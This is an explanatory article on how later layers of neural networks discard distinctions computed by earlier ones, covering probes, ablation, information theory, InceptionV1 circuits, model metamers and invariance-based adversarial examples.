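# What the later layers of a neural network discard from earlier ones, and whether honesty and intent survive

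## What it means for a layer to discard a distinction

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image, a recording or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers. Later layers are closer to the output. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, from which the next layer computes its own. Each activation comes from one unit, which typically multiplies the incoming numbers by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation, max(0, x), is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit.

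Networks have to discard some distinctions. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, should give the same answer whichever way the animal faces. *The many faces of deep learning* (Vicente, 2019) illustrates this with addition. Someone who learns only that a sum came to 7 cannot tell whether the numbers were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. "Discard" can mean three things, however. A distinction that an early layer computes may be absent from a later one, present but hard to extract, or easy to extract but unused by the rest of the network. Anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its activations needs to know which of these is the case. If the distinction is absent, no method can recover it from that layer. If it is merely unused, it may be easy to read but reveal little about what the model will do.

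Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The standard account of this design is Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. But a later layer does not have to respond to everything in the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream (a few directions out of a great many) and that later layers read them from there.

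### Tools and terms

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, without changing the network. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, and a property is linearly readable if a linear probe can recover it. Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is what random guessing would give, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

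Probes read activations without changing them. Ablation removes a direction or feature from the activations to test how this affects the output. Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another run to test what they control.

A unit or layer is invariant to a change in the input if its activations stay the same, and equivariant if they change in a matching, predictable way. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, write equivariance as f(gx) = g f(x), where g is the change (a rotation, say) and f is the network up to that layer. Transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then transforming its activations. Invariance is the special case f(gx) = f(x).

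### One distinction in four states

Suppose a network's only input, x, is either +2 or −2. Its first layer has two units, r1 = max(0, x) and r2 = max(0, −x), so an input of +2 gives the pair (2, 0) and an input of −2 gives (0, 2). A unit in the next layer computes y = r1 + r2, which is 2 in both cases. The first layer is equivariant to flipping the sign of x because the flip swaps r1 and r2. Since the flip doesn't change y, y is invariant to it.

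Image networks build invariance in a similar way. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) describe a general method of making an equivariant representation and then summing over it. Summing over positions removes a feature's exact location, and summing over units that apply rotated copies of the same filter removes its rotation. They shuffled the connections between filters in trained networks, which destroys the second kind of summing but spares the first. The networks still grew less sensitive to small deformations with depth, but their sensitivity curves no longer matched the originals, so the original networks evidently used both kinds.

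The value y does not preserve the sign of x. The inputs +2 and −2 had different activations earlier but now give the same y, so no method that receives only y can tell them apart. The null space of a set of weights is the set of all changes to the incoming numbers that leave the weighted sum unchanged. Going from +2 to −2 changes (r1, r2) by (−2, +2). With weights (1, 1), the weighted sum changes by 1 × (−2) + 1 × (+2) = 0, so this change lies in the null space. Kvinge and colleagues prove more generally that an exact invariance reached by an early layer persists in all later ones, but they add that trained networks do not generally reach exact invariance.

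The sign is lost only because the two weights are exactly equal. Had they been 1 and 0.999, y would be 2 for one input and 1.998 for the other, and a sufficiently precise probe could still recover the sign. Erasure also depends on which inputs can occur. The unit r1 gives zero for both −2 and −5, but this loses nothing if −5 never occurs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes this distinction for transformers: their components can send different vectors to the same result when the vectors are arbitrary, but the models are invertible on a suitably restricted set of inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts get different activations. Redundancy in the input can also preserve information that a network neglects. A neglected pixel often looks like its neighbours, so its value may still be recoverable. For this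 reason, *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses separate measures for the pixels that a network neglects in computing a feature and the pixels that nobody could reconstruct from it.

If we add a skip connection, a path that carries r1 and r2 forward unchanged, the second layer holds r1, r2 and y together. The sign is linearly readable again because the weighted sum r1 − r2 equals x, and a probe that uses this sum has an AUROC of 1. But if the network's output is 3y, it equals 6 for both inputs. Patching the carried copies of r1 and r2 from a run on −2 into a run on +2 leaves the output at 6, so the network does not use the sign even though a probe can read it.

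If the output is instead y + r1 − r2, the sign is used downstream, meaning that changing its representation at this layer changes the network's output. The output is now 4 for +2 and 0 for −2, and the same patch turns the 4 into a 0. Ablating the direction (1, −1) from the carried pair turns both (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (1, 1), so the output is 2 for either input. The second layer's unmodified activations and the probe's perfect score are the same in both networks, so only the interventions distinguish the two networks.

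Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the whole method: a probe may show that activations correlate with a property, and that leaves open whether the model relies on it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the matter on BERT, an early transformer language model, by removing properties from its activations and watching the effect on its behaviour. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. (Later experiments on counting objects and judging truth separate the readable from the used in newer models.)

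An example of the remaining state, present but not linearly readable, needs a second input. Let v also be +2 or −2, and let two units carry x and v unchanged. The distinction is whether exactly one of the two is positive (the exclusive-or). This is true for (+2, −2) and (−2, +2), where the signs differ, and false for (+2, +2) and (−2, −2), where they agree. Although x and v determine the answer, no linear probe can get all four cases right. Such a probe computes ax + bv + c, with constants a, b and c, and checks whether the result is positive. Its scores add up to 2c over the two cases where the signs differ, because the terms in x and v cancel, and the same is true over the two cases where they agree. A correct probe would need positive scores in the first pair and negative scores in the second, which is impossible because the sums are equal. Every linear probe here has an AUROC of exactly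 0.5, but one with a well-placed threshold can still get three of the four cases right, so accuracy and AUROC can give different impressions of the same probe.

A probe that can multiply x by v answers the question at once. Some researchers argue for always using the most powerful probe they can train, since a weak probe underestimates what is there. But a powerful probe can compute the property itself instead of reading it from the layer. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels that a probe could learn only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, while more complex probes often did well on both. So "linearly readable" is a convention with a practical justification, and a property may still be present when a linear probe fails to find it.

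### Why probes can improve while information shrinks

Information theory puts a limit on what later layers can contain. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, on average. The data processing inequality covers any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y, and states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, says that "information shrinks". In a neural network, this means that a layer cannot contain more information about the input, or about any property of it, than the layer before it.

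Probes often do better on later layers than on earlier ones. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict each photograph's category. The error rate was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. Part of that fall comes from the method, because they averaged each channel (one filter's responses across the image) before fitting the probe, which left three numbers for the pixels and 2,048 for the last block. But across six successive blocks with 1,024 channels each, the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51.

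There is no contradiction, as the exclusive-or shows. Feed the sum s = x + v into the small network in place of x, so that r1 = max(0, s), r2 = max(0, −s) and y = r1 + r2. With the four input pairs equally likely:

| Stage | Values for (+2, +2), (+2, −2), (−2, +2), (−2, −2) | Bits about the input | Best linear AUROC for "the signs agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and v | the pairs themselves | 2 | 0.5 |
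| s | 4, 0, 0, −4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| r1 and r2 | (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 4) | 1.5 | 1 |
| y | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the information about the input is lost. The one bit that answers the question remains at every stage, but its form changes. The fold sends 4 and −4 to the same value, which erases the sign of s and makes y a direct answer to whether the signs agree. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of this. It defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power, such as a linear probe, and information in that sense can increase through computation.

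Skip connections and attention slightly complicate how the inequality applies to real architectures. With a skip connection, the relevant stage includes whatever the connection carries, so y alone may lack a distinction that the layer as a whole retains. In a transformer, attention moves information between token positions, so the residual stream at one position can gain information about the text in later layers, though all the positions together cannot.

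### The information bottleneck, and what recent measurements find

Researchers have long disputed a stronger claim, that training itself compresses the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, 2017) reported that after a short phase of fitting the labels, the layers of their small networks slowly lost information about the input. They believed this was largely why networks do well on new examples. To get a finite estimate of the information, they sorted each activation into one of 30 bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019) found no such compression phase with ReLU units, and found networks that did well on new examples without compressing. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018) pointed out that in noiseless networks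 like the original ones, the true amount of information a layer holds about the input is either infinite or constant, so it cannot fall. The binned estimate fell because activations for inputs of the same class drew together and landed in the same bins, as 2 and 1.998 would, while remaining different numbers. Geiger (*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and came to a similar view. More recently, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (*Learning is Forgetting*, 2026) reported the two phases in the training of the language models OLMo2 7B and 32B, but not in the 1B version. Their estimate also groups activations, softly and by direction, so it too may be tracking how they cluster.

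A trained transformer can keep a lot of information that it doesn't need for its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that take both pictures and text, and asked them to say in one word whether each image contained a certain object. At the best layer, linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of background objects not mentioned in any question, though the target object's position was harder to recover. The scores for "yes" and "no", which determine the answer, mainly contained information that could change it, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. They note that residual connections tend to inhibit compression.

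Image classifiers with less room to carry information forward lose more from layer to layer, though not evenly. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of the variation in a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output, one small patch at a time, in nine such classifiers. Among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, the share fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine. The number of directions in which the input patches varied, relative to the number of output channels, predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. Layers with enough channels lost almost nothing, however late they came. The low figures are lower bounds on what the outputs retain, because larger decoders recovered more and because neighbouring patches overlap,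 so information missing from the output at one location may still be present at the next.

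## Direction and sign in image networks

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google developed in the mid-2010s and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is a convolutional network, meaning each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined its units and the weights between them in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), and found that many units are transformed copies of one another. Separate units in earlier layers respond to different orientations, colours or directions, and some later units add these responses together, removing the distinction.

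### Rotated copies of one feature

The best-studied copies are curve detectors. InceptionV1 has a family of ten, each responding to curves in a different orientation. At any position in the image, their activations form a list of ten numbers, and rotating the image around that position shifts the numbers along the list. The family is therefore approximately equivariant to rotation, although each unit responds to only a narrow range of orientations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues checked this in *Zoom In* (2020) by rotating photographs that strongly activated one detector. Its response gradually faded as the next detector's rose. They also set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one.

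The ten detectors leave gaps between their preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few features from a large learned set, and found features that respond to curves in some of the missing orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the neurons and these extra features are all parts of one continuous structure. Their tool gives each feature a group of directions instead of a single one, and one group of 16 stayed active for curves in every orientation. They rotated a synthetic curve through a full turn and split the group's response into harmonics, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first harmonic accounted for 59% of the variance, the second for 18% and the third for 12%.

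If θ is a curve's orientation, turning the curve by 180° so that it faces the opposite way changes the sign of a first harmonic such as cos θ but leaves a second harmonic such as cos 2θ unchanged, because 2θ changes by a full 360°. Some units in InceptionV1 respond equally to orientations 180° apart, and Fel and colleagues explain them as reading from the second harmonic. If they are right, the layer still holds the direction in its first harmonic, and these units just don't respond to it. However, their evidence is a decomposition of the activations, and they did not alter the harmonics to see what changed in later layers.

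### Merging left-facing and right-facing dog heads

In the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs more common. ImageNet contains about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of the network's units respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. At each step, units in one pathway have negative weights to units in the other, so a strong response in one suppresses the other. Later units take positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. They call this pattern "unioning over cases".

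This example of the merge uses invented numbers and one unit per stage. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head in an early layer. A left-facing dog gives l = 5 and r = 1, because fur and eyes provide a little evidence for both. The next layer computes L = max(0, l − r) and R = max(0, r − l). The merged unit then computes H = L + R.

| Invented input | l, r | L, R | H | l + r, for comparison |
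|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing dog | 5, 1 | 4, 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Right-facing dog | 1, 5 | 0, 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Jumble of parts facing both ways | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No dog | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the earlier r1 and r2 example with l − r in place of x, so H does not preserve which way the head faced. The last column shows what the negative weights contribute. A unit that added l and r would also ignore direction, but it would respond most strongly to the jumble, which isn't a dog's head. H responds only when there is evidence for one side without the other, so it behaves somewhat like an exclusive-or. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this solution, since a detector for jumbled parts would have been much simpler.

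The real circuit also handles position. The merged unit has positive weights over a region of the image for each kind of head, and the two regions extend from the centre in different directions, which brings the snouts to the same point. The table also simplifies the circuit. Some parts of heads influence the later head detectors directly, bypassing the left and right pathways, and Olah and colleagues warn that supposed copies may differ slightly in their wiring, which would leave a trace of the direction in H. An invariant unit also doesn't make its whole layer invariant, because other units in the layer may still respond to only one side. *Zoom In* bases its account on the weights and on the images that activate each unit. Olah and colleagues planned to test the account by editing the weights but had not yet done so.

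### Colour contrast

A colour-contrast unit responds to one hue on one side of its receptive field and the opposite hue on the other, such as green on the left and purple on the right. These units vary in hue and orientation, and swapping the two hues has the same effect as turning the unit by 180°.

InceptionV1 combines several green-purple contrast units into a centre-surround unit, which responds to a green spot on purple or to a purple spot on green. At the right edge of a green spot, green lies to the left and purple to the right. At the left edge the order is reversed, and at the top and bottom the change runs vertically. The weights follow this geometry, so each contrast unit contributes at the part of the edge that matches its orientation. Rotating the pattern changes which contrast unit responds at which place, but the total stays about the same. Olah and colleagues point out that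 the reverse also occurs. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, get their orientation from inputs that have none, through the same weight pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged.

Line detectors discard the hues that contrast units distinguish but keep the orientation of the contrast. A vertical line detector has positive weights from contrast units whose colours change across the line, from left to right, and negative weights from those whose colours change along it. The positive weights cover all hues, so the detector responds more strongly if the line separates two colours, whichever colour is on which side. Olah and colleagues describe the circuit as equivariant to rotation and invariant to hue.

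### Phase invariance

Sliding a pattern of black and white stripes sideways by half a period swaps the dark and light bars, which reverses the pattern's sign. The position of the bars within the cycle is called the phase, and a unit is phase-invariant if it responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation whatever their phase.

Most filters in InceptionV1's first layer respond either to colour contrasts or to a small patch of stripes. The stripe filters, called Gabor filters, nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Some second-layer units add the responses of such pairs, so they respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark.

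A single pair is not enough for full phase invariance. Suppose stripes with phase φ give one filter a weighted sum of cos φ. After ReLU, the outputs of the filter and its negative add up to |cos φ|, which is 1 at 0° but zero at 90°. A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, gives |sin φ|, which is largest where the first pair gives zero. The total |cos φ| + |sin φ| varies only between 1 and about 1.41. Squaring each pair's output before adding removes this variation, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 at every phase. Neuroscientists use both versions as models of complex cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of any phase. The squared version is called the energy model. Hubel and Wiesel discovered complex cells in cats and proposed that each one pools the responses of several simple cells, which prefer particular phases.

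In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues looked for phase invariance in VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier. For each unit, they synthesised images that all activated it strongly but were as different from one another as possible. In the fifth convolutional layer, they could make the images at least twice as different, and up to 100 times for some units, while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. Units in a network with the same design but random weights were much less invariant, so training produced most of this invariance.

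They then isolated phase by synthesising a texture twice as wide as the region of the image that a unit responds to, and optimising it so that every crop would activate the unit. A phase-invariant unit should respond to these crops about as strongly as to images made for it individually. A fair number of units in VGG-19 did. One of them responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the lines' position or orientation. Other units responded to shapes in particular places but tolerated small local distortions. Units that scored high on one kind of tolerance tended to score low on the other. Later layers tended to be less phase-invariant than earlier ones, so a network doesn't simply become more invariant to everything with depth.

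ResNet-50 was trained on the same task as VGG-19 and classified images about equally well, but it had almost no phase-invariant units in the corresponding layers. Cadena and colleagues did not establish why. They note that ResNet-50 has skip connections and VGG-19 does not, which could matter. A skip connection carries any phase dependence in earlier values forward unless the layers it skips cancel it. But the two networks also differ in depth and layer design, and the study did not compare otherwise identical networks with and without skip connections. It also tested only single units. A weighted sum of several ResNet-50 units might be phase-invariant even if none of them is.

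### Orientation information in VGG-16 rises and then falls

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) followed several visual properties through VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19 with 13 convolutional layers. They sampled 250 units from each layer, ran 1,500 ImageNet photographs through the network and estimated the mutual information between each unit's activation and a property of the part of the image that the unit receives. To compare different properties and layers, they divided the result by the property's entropy (the number of bits needed to specify it).

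Information about the orientation of the most prominent edge rose steeply, peaked in the fifth convolutional layer and then dropped sharply. Information about corners, measured as the orientations of the two most prominent edges, also peaked in the fifth layer but fell more gradually. Information about contrast peaked in the third layer. Information about the image's category stayed low for the first half of the network and rose abruptly near the end.

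Information about overall brightness followed a simpler pattern, falling from the first layer on. Muratore and colleagues attribute the large first-layer loss to filters whose positive and negative weights nearly cancel out, so brightening every pixel equally hardly changes the weighted sum.

The rise in orientation information is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information in a whole layer, not in each unit. Information spread over many units can become concentrated in one. It can also spread out again, so the later fall does not prove that the layer as a whole has lost the orientation.

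Later units also receive larger parts of the image, and this alone might have changed the measurements. Muratore and colleagues therefore repeated them on a VGG-16 with random weights. This untrained network showed no such rise and fall, and its late layers had more orientation information than those of the trained network.

In a second, more direct test of the pruning, Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer and gave all later layers random weights. If the architecture caused the loss, information should have declined in the random layers as well. Instead, information about contrast kept growing through the random convolutional layers and dropped only near the end, in the second fully connected layer (a layer in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer). Information about brightness did decline, but it stayed higher than in the fully trained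 network. This is good evidence that training causes the pruning of contrast and adds to the loss of brightness. The evidence is weaker for orientation and corners, because the researchers did not report this control for them and an untrained network never builds up much orientation information to lose.

### How networks lose position

Tomasini and colleagues used a shuffling test to show that trained networks pool both over positions and across channels. They also analysed the filters to see where each kind of pooling occurs. A three-by-three filter with nine equal weights gives the same response to a bright dot on any of its nine pixels, so it pools over positions without being designed as a pooling layer. In VGG11, trained on a set of small photographs called CIFAR10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother during training, which brought them closer to this uniform filter. The filters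 in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not, and in those layers the drop in sensitivity to small deformations depended more on combinations of channels. In networks trained on ImageNet, the filters became smoother in every layer but the first.

To study pooling over positions alone, Tomasini and colleagues trained networks to classify images with only two bright pixels by whether the distance between them was above or below a threshold. The pixels' exact location did not matter. The networks learned nearly uniform filters, which blur each bright pixel. After k layers, the width of the blur is proportional to √k, and the sensitivity to moving a pixel by one place is proportional to 1/k. Moving a pixel still changes the activations a little, so later layers retain some information about its position.

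The same pooling makes the networks more sensitive to random noise. Positive and negative noise would largely cancel in a sum over many pixels, but ReLU removes the negative values first, so the positive ones add up. In the two-pixel task, sensitivity to noise grew in proportion to √k. Tomasini and colleagues also found that photograph classifiers with lower error rates tended to be less sensitive to deformations and more sensitive to noise.

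Pooling over positions can also remove the direction a head faces. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) rendered three-dimensional objects from nine angles, from one profile to the other, and recorded the activations of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They gave each layer an index that is high if its activations differ between views but match for mirrored views, such as the left and right profiles. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in every convolutional layer but jumped above 0.6 at the first fully connected layer. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump. Only part of the direction is lost, since a profile still gives different activations from a frontal view.

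When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the first fully connected layer with a plain average over positions, the index was nearly as high, so the jump does not require weights that pair left with right. In their account, training makes the last convolutional layer approximately equivariant to reflection, meaning that mirroring the image approximately mirrors each channel's map of responses. If a channel's responses from left to right were (3, 0, 1), the mirrored image would give (1, 0, 3), and both would average 4/3. Averaging discards the positions of the responses, which held the information about direction.

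In the dog-head circuit, by contrast, left and right have separate channels. Averaging each channel over positions would leave left and right separate, so the network also has to add the channels together. VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, showed the same pattern as AlexNet, but a vision transformer, which is not convolutional, did not.

### When copies have to arise

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under certain conditions, a symmetry of the whole network must appear in every layer. The main condition is that the weights are identifiable, meaning that any other weights that compute the same function can differ from them only in trivial ways, such as the order of units within a layer. The proof allows for unused and duplicate units.

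If a classifier gives exactly the same output for every image and its mirror image, mirroring each filter in its first layer doesn't change the function it computes. Applying a mirrored filter to an image gives the same number as applying the original filter to the mirrored image. The modified network's output for any image is therefore the original network's output for the mirrored image, which is also its output for the image itself. If the weights are identifiable, the mirrored filters must be the original filters in a different order, perhaps with some trivial rescaling. Each filter is then either symmetric or has a mirrored partner in the same layer.

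The general theorem covers other groups of transformations and outputs that change along with the input. It states that each layer is equivariant under some action of the group on its activations, but it doesn't specify which action. A mirror-invariant classifier could therefore have symmetric filters from the first layer, or represent left and right separately for many layers and merge them late.

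Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated this by training small networks on CIFAR10 and, during the second half of training, penalizing them for treating mirrored images differently. With the activation function tanh, for which mathematicians have proved identifiability, the networks learned symmetric filters and filters with mirrored partners. Some partners had their signs reversed, which tanh permits because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

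For deep ReLU networks, identifiability is still an open problem. One obstacle is the identity max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, which also made the sign readable as r1 − r2 in the earlier example. Because of this identity, a unit and its negative can together pass a signal on as if there were no ReLU, which leaves more freedom in the weights. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, satisfies the same identity, and the networks that used GELU learned many filters with negated copies, especially when trained to reproduce the input image. The theorem does not cover skip connections either.

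The theorem does not strictly apply to InceptionV1, which uses ReLU and responds only roughly alike to a photograph and its mirror image. The argument still fits the mirrored dog heads better than the ten curve detectors. A mirrored photograph of a dog looks natural and has the same label, but Farzmahdi and colleagues note that a photograph turned on its side looks unnatural. Training therefore does little to make the classifier as a whole invariant to rotation, and the rotated curve detectors may exist only because upright photographs contain curves in every orientation.

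## Images a network cannot tell apart

Most of the experiments described so far tested for a property chosen in advance, such as the direction a head faces or the phase of a set of stripes. Researchers can also find what a layer discards without first guessing a property. They search for an input that is very different from a chosen one but produces the same activations in that layer, and the differences between the two show what the layer discards. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls these inputs model metamers, after the term in colour vision for physically different mixtures of light that look identical to people.

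### How to make a model metamer

The first step is to record the activations A that a natural image produces at a chosen layer. A second image starts as random noise and produces activations A′. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the second image's pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

which is the size of the mismatch relative to the size of the original activations. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps per image. They put no other constraint on the result, so it could differ from the original in any way that the layer did not register.

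The unit y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) from the earlier example shows how this works. The reference input +2 gives y = 2. If the search starts from x = −0.5, where y is 0.5, it raises y by making x more negative and stops at −2. It has discovered that y loses the sign, although nobody told it to consider signs. Had it started from +0.5, it would have returned to +2 and revealed nothing, so a search can miss an invariance. (Run on a language model, where different texts give different activations, a search can instead recover the original text.)

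If two images match at one layer, they also match at every later layer, unless a skip connection bypasses the matched layer. Feather and colleagues therefore matched images only at points where all the branches had rejoined. The images could still differ at earlier layers, and they generally did.

The search never finds an exact match, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations resembled the original's more closely than chance would explain. They judged chance from a million random pairs of training examples. The correlations between the metamer's activations and the original's were typically close to 1. Such a close match shows that a difference obvious to people has become very small at that layer, but, as with 2 and 1.998, it does not prove that the difference has been erased.

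### What people saw and heard

Feather and colleagues used ten image networks to make metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer. For speech, the researchers used 400 two-second clips and two networks trained to recognise words. Participants typed the word in the middle of the clip, choosing from 793 possibilities. About 20 people took part in each experiment. In earlier laboratory tests of the same tasks, people had identified about 89% of natural images and 86% of natural speech clips.

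The test was whether people could name the object or word, not whether they could tell a metamer from its original. A network trained only to recognise chairs need not preserve everything a person can see in a photograph of one. But if it discards only what is irrelevant to the task, its metamers should still look like chairs.

Metamers from early layers usually resembled their originals. In all twelve networks, people recognised metamers from deeper layers less often. For images from the last layers, their accuracy was close to chance (1 in 16), and late metamers of speech were also mostly unrecognisable. Many late metamers looked or sounded like noise, and people's wrong answers to the late images followed no detectable pattern. The networks still recognised the metamers as well as the originals.

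Training with category labels was not the cause, because four image networks trained without labels gave similar results. The networks' well-known reliance on texture was not the cause either, because training that reduced it did not make the metamers more recognisable.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across all the image and speech networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of what a late layer discards is therefore specific to that network. Merging left-facing and right-facing dog heads, as InceptionV1 does, helps any image classifier with its task, but the task does not require treating a particular pattern of noise as a dog.

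These metamers are unlike anything in the training data, so they are limited evidence of how a network behaves in ordinary use. Feather and colleagues point out that many different functions fit the same training examples, so networks can respond alike to natural images and differently to others. A layer that responds the same way to an unrecognisable metamer and the original image may still separate natural photographs very well.

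### Changing the image while the scores stay fixed

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided approximate matching by building a classifier in which every step is invertible. Its last layer, z, contains as many numbers as the input image, and the image can be computed exactly from z. A small part of z, called z_s, holds the class scores, which are 10 numbers for handwritten digits or 1,000 for ImageNet. The remaining numbers, z_n, do not affect the classification. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between those of two ordinary classifiers, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

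Jacobsen and colleagues made new images by combining z_s from one image with z_n from another and running the network backwards. Each result looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. This worked for almost any image and any set of scores. An ordinary ResNet152 had the same weakness, but they had to search for the images, and the scores matched only approximately.

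They call these images invariance-based adversarial examples. Let G be the network up to some layer, and let o(x) be the category that a person would assign to image x. An image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example of x if

G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

Here the network is not sensitive enough to changes in the image. The more familiar kind of adversarial example shows the opposite problem, where a change too small for people to notice makes the classifier give a different answer.

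The invertible network's last layer as a whole lost no information about the image. With handwritten digits, the digit's identity was easy to read even from z_n, the part of the layer that could not affect the network's answer. A separate classifier that received only z_n had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own scores.

### Why ordinary training permits this

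Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This pushes the scores to carry as much information as possible about the label y. In an invertible network, the total information that the image carries about the label splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The second part is what z_n adds once the scores are known. If the scores determine the label of every training image, this part is zero, and the loss does not push the network to use more evidence. For example, if texture and shape are each enough to identify an animal in the training photographs, a network that uses only texture can reach the same loss as one that uses both.

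Jacobsen and colleagues give an example with two spheres in 100 dimensions, centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 10. The task is to decide which sphere a point lies on. Their classifier calculates the point's distance from the origin using only the first 99 coordinates, and answers "outer" if the result exceeds 5.5. One coordinate usually contributes only about a hundredth of the squared distance, so leaving it out has little effect, and the classifier reached perfect accuracy on ordinary data. But increasing the last coordinate alone can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer, and accuracy fell to chance on points changed this way.

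They found the same problem in trained networks. In one set of digit images, they added a single pixel whose position revealed the correct class. A ResNet made no errors in training, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the pixel, even though the digits were intact. The training labels were consistent both with recognizing the digit's shape, which a person would consider the whole task, and with finding the pixel.

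The paper's alternative objective, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier trained to predict the label from z_n. The main network is trained to make this classifier fail while still predicting the label from z_s, which forces it to move evidence about the class out of z_n, the unused numbers. Another term pushes z_s and z_n toward statistical independence. On ordinary digits, the error when classifying from z_s barely changed (0.38%), while the error when classifying from z_n rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Swapping z_n between images now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. With the new objective, the invertible network's error on images missing the revealing pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

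The repair is partial. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so z_n still held a good deal of information about the class, but the proof that the new objective protects the scores assumes that z_n holds none. Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the objective only on digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

### What reduces the mismatch

Adversarial training helps more than most other changes. At each training step, an algorithm finds a small change to the image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Feather and colleagues found that this made metamers more recognisable in every image network they tried, while training on random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from late layers less often than natural images.

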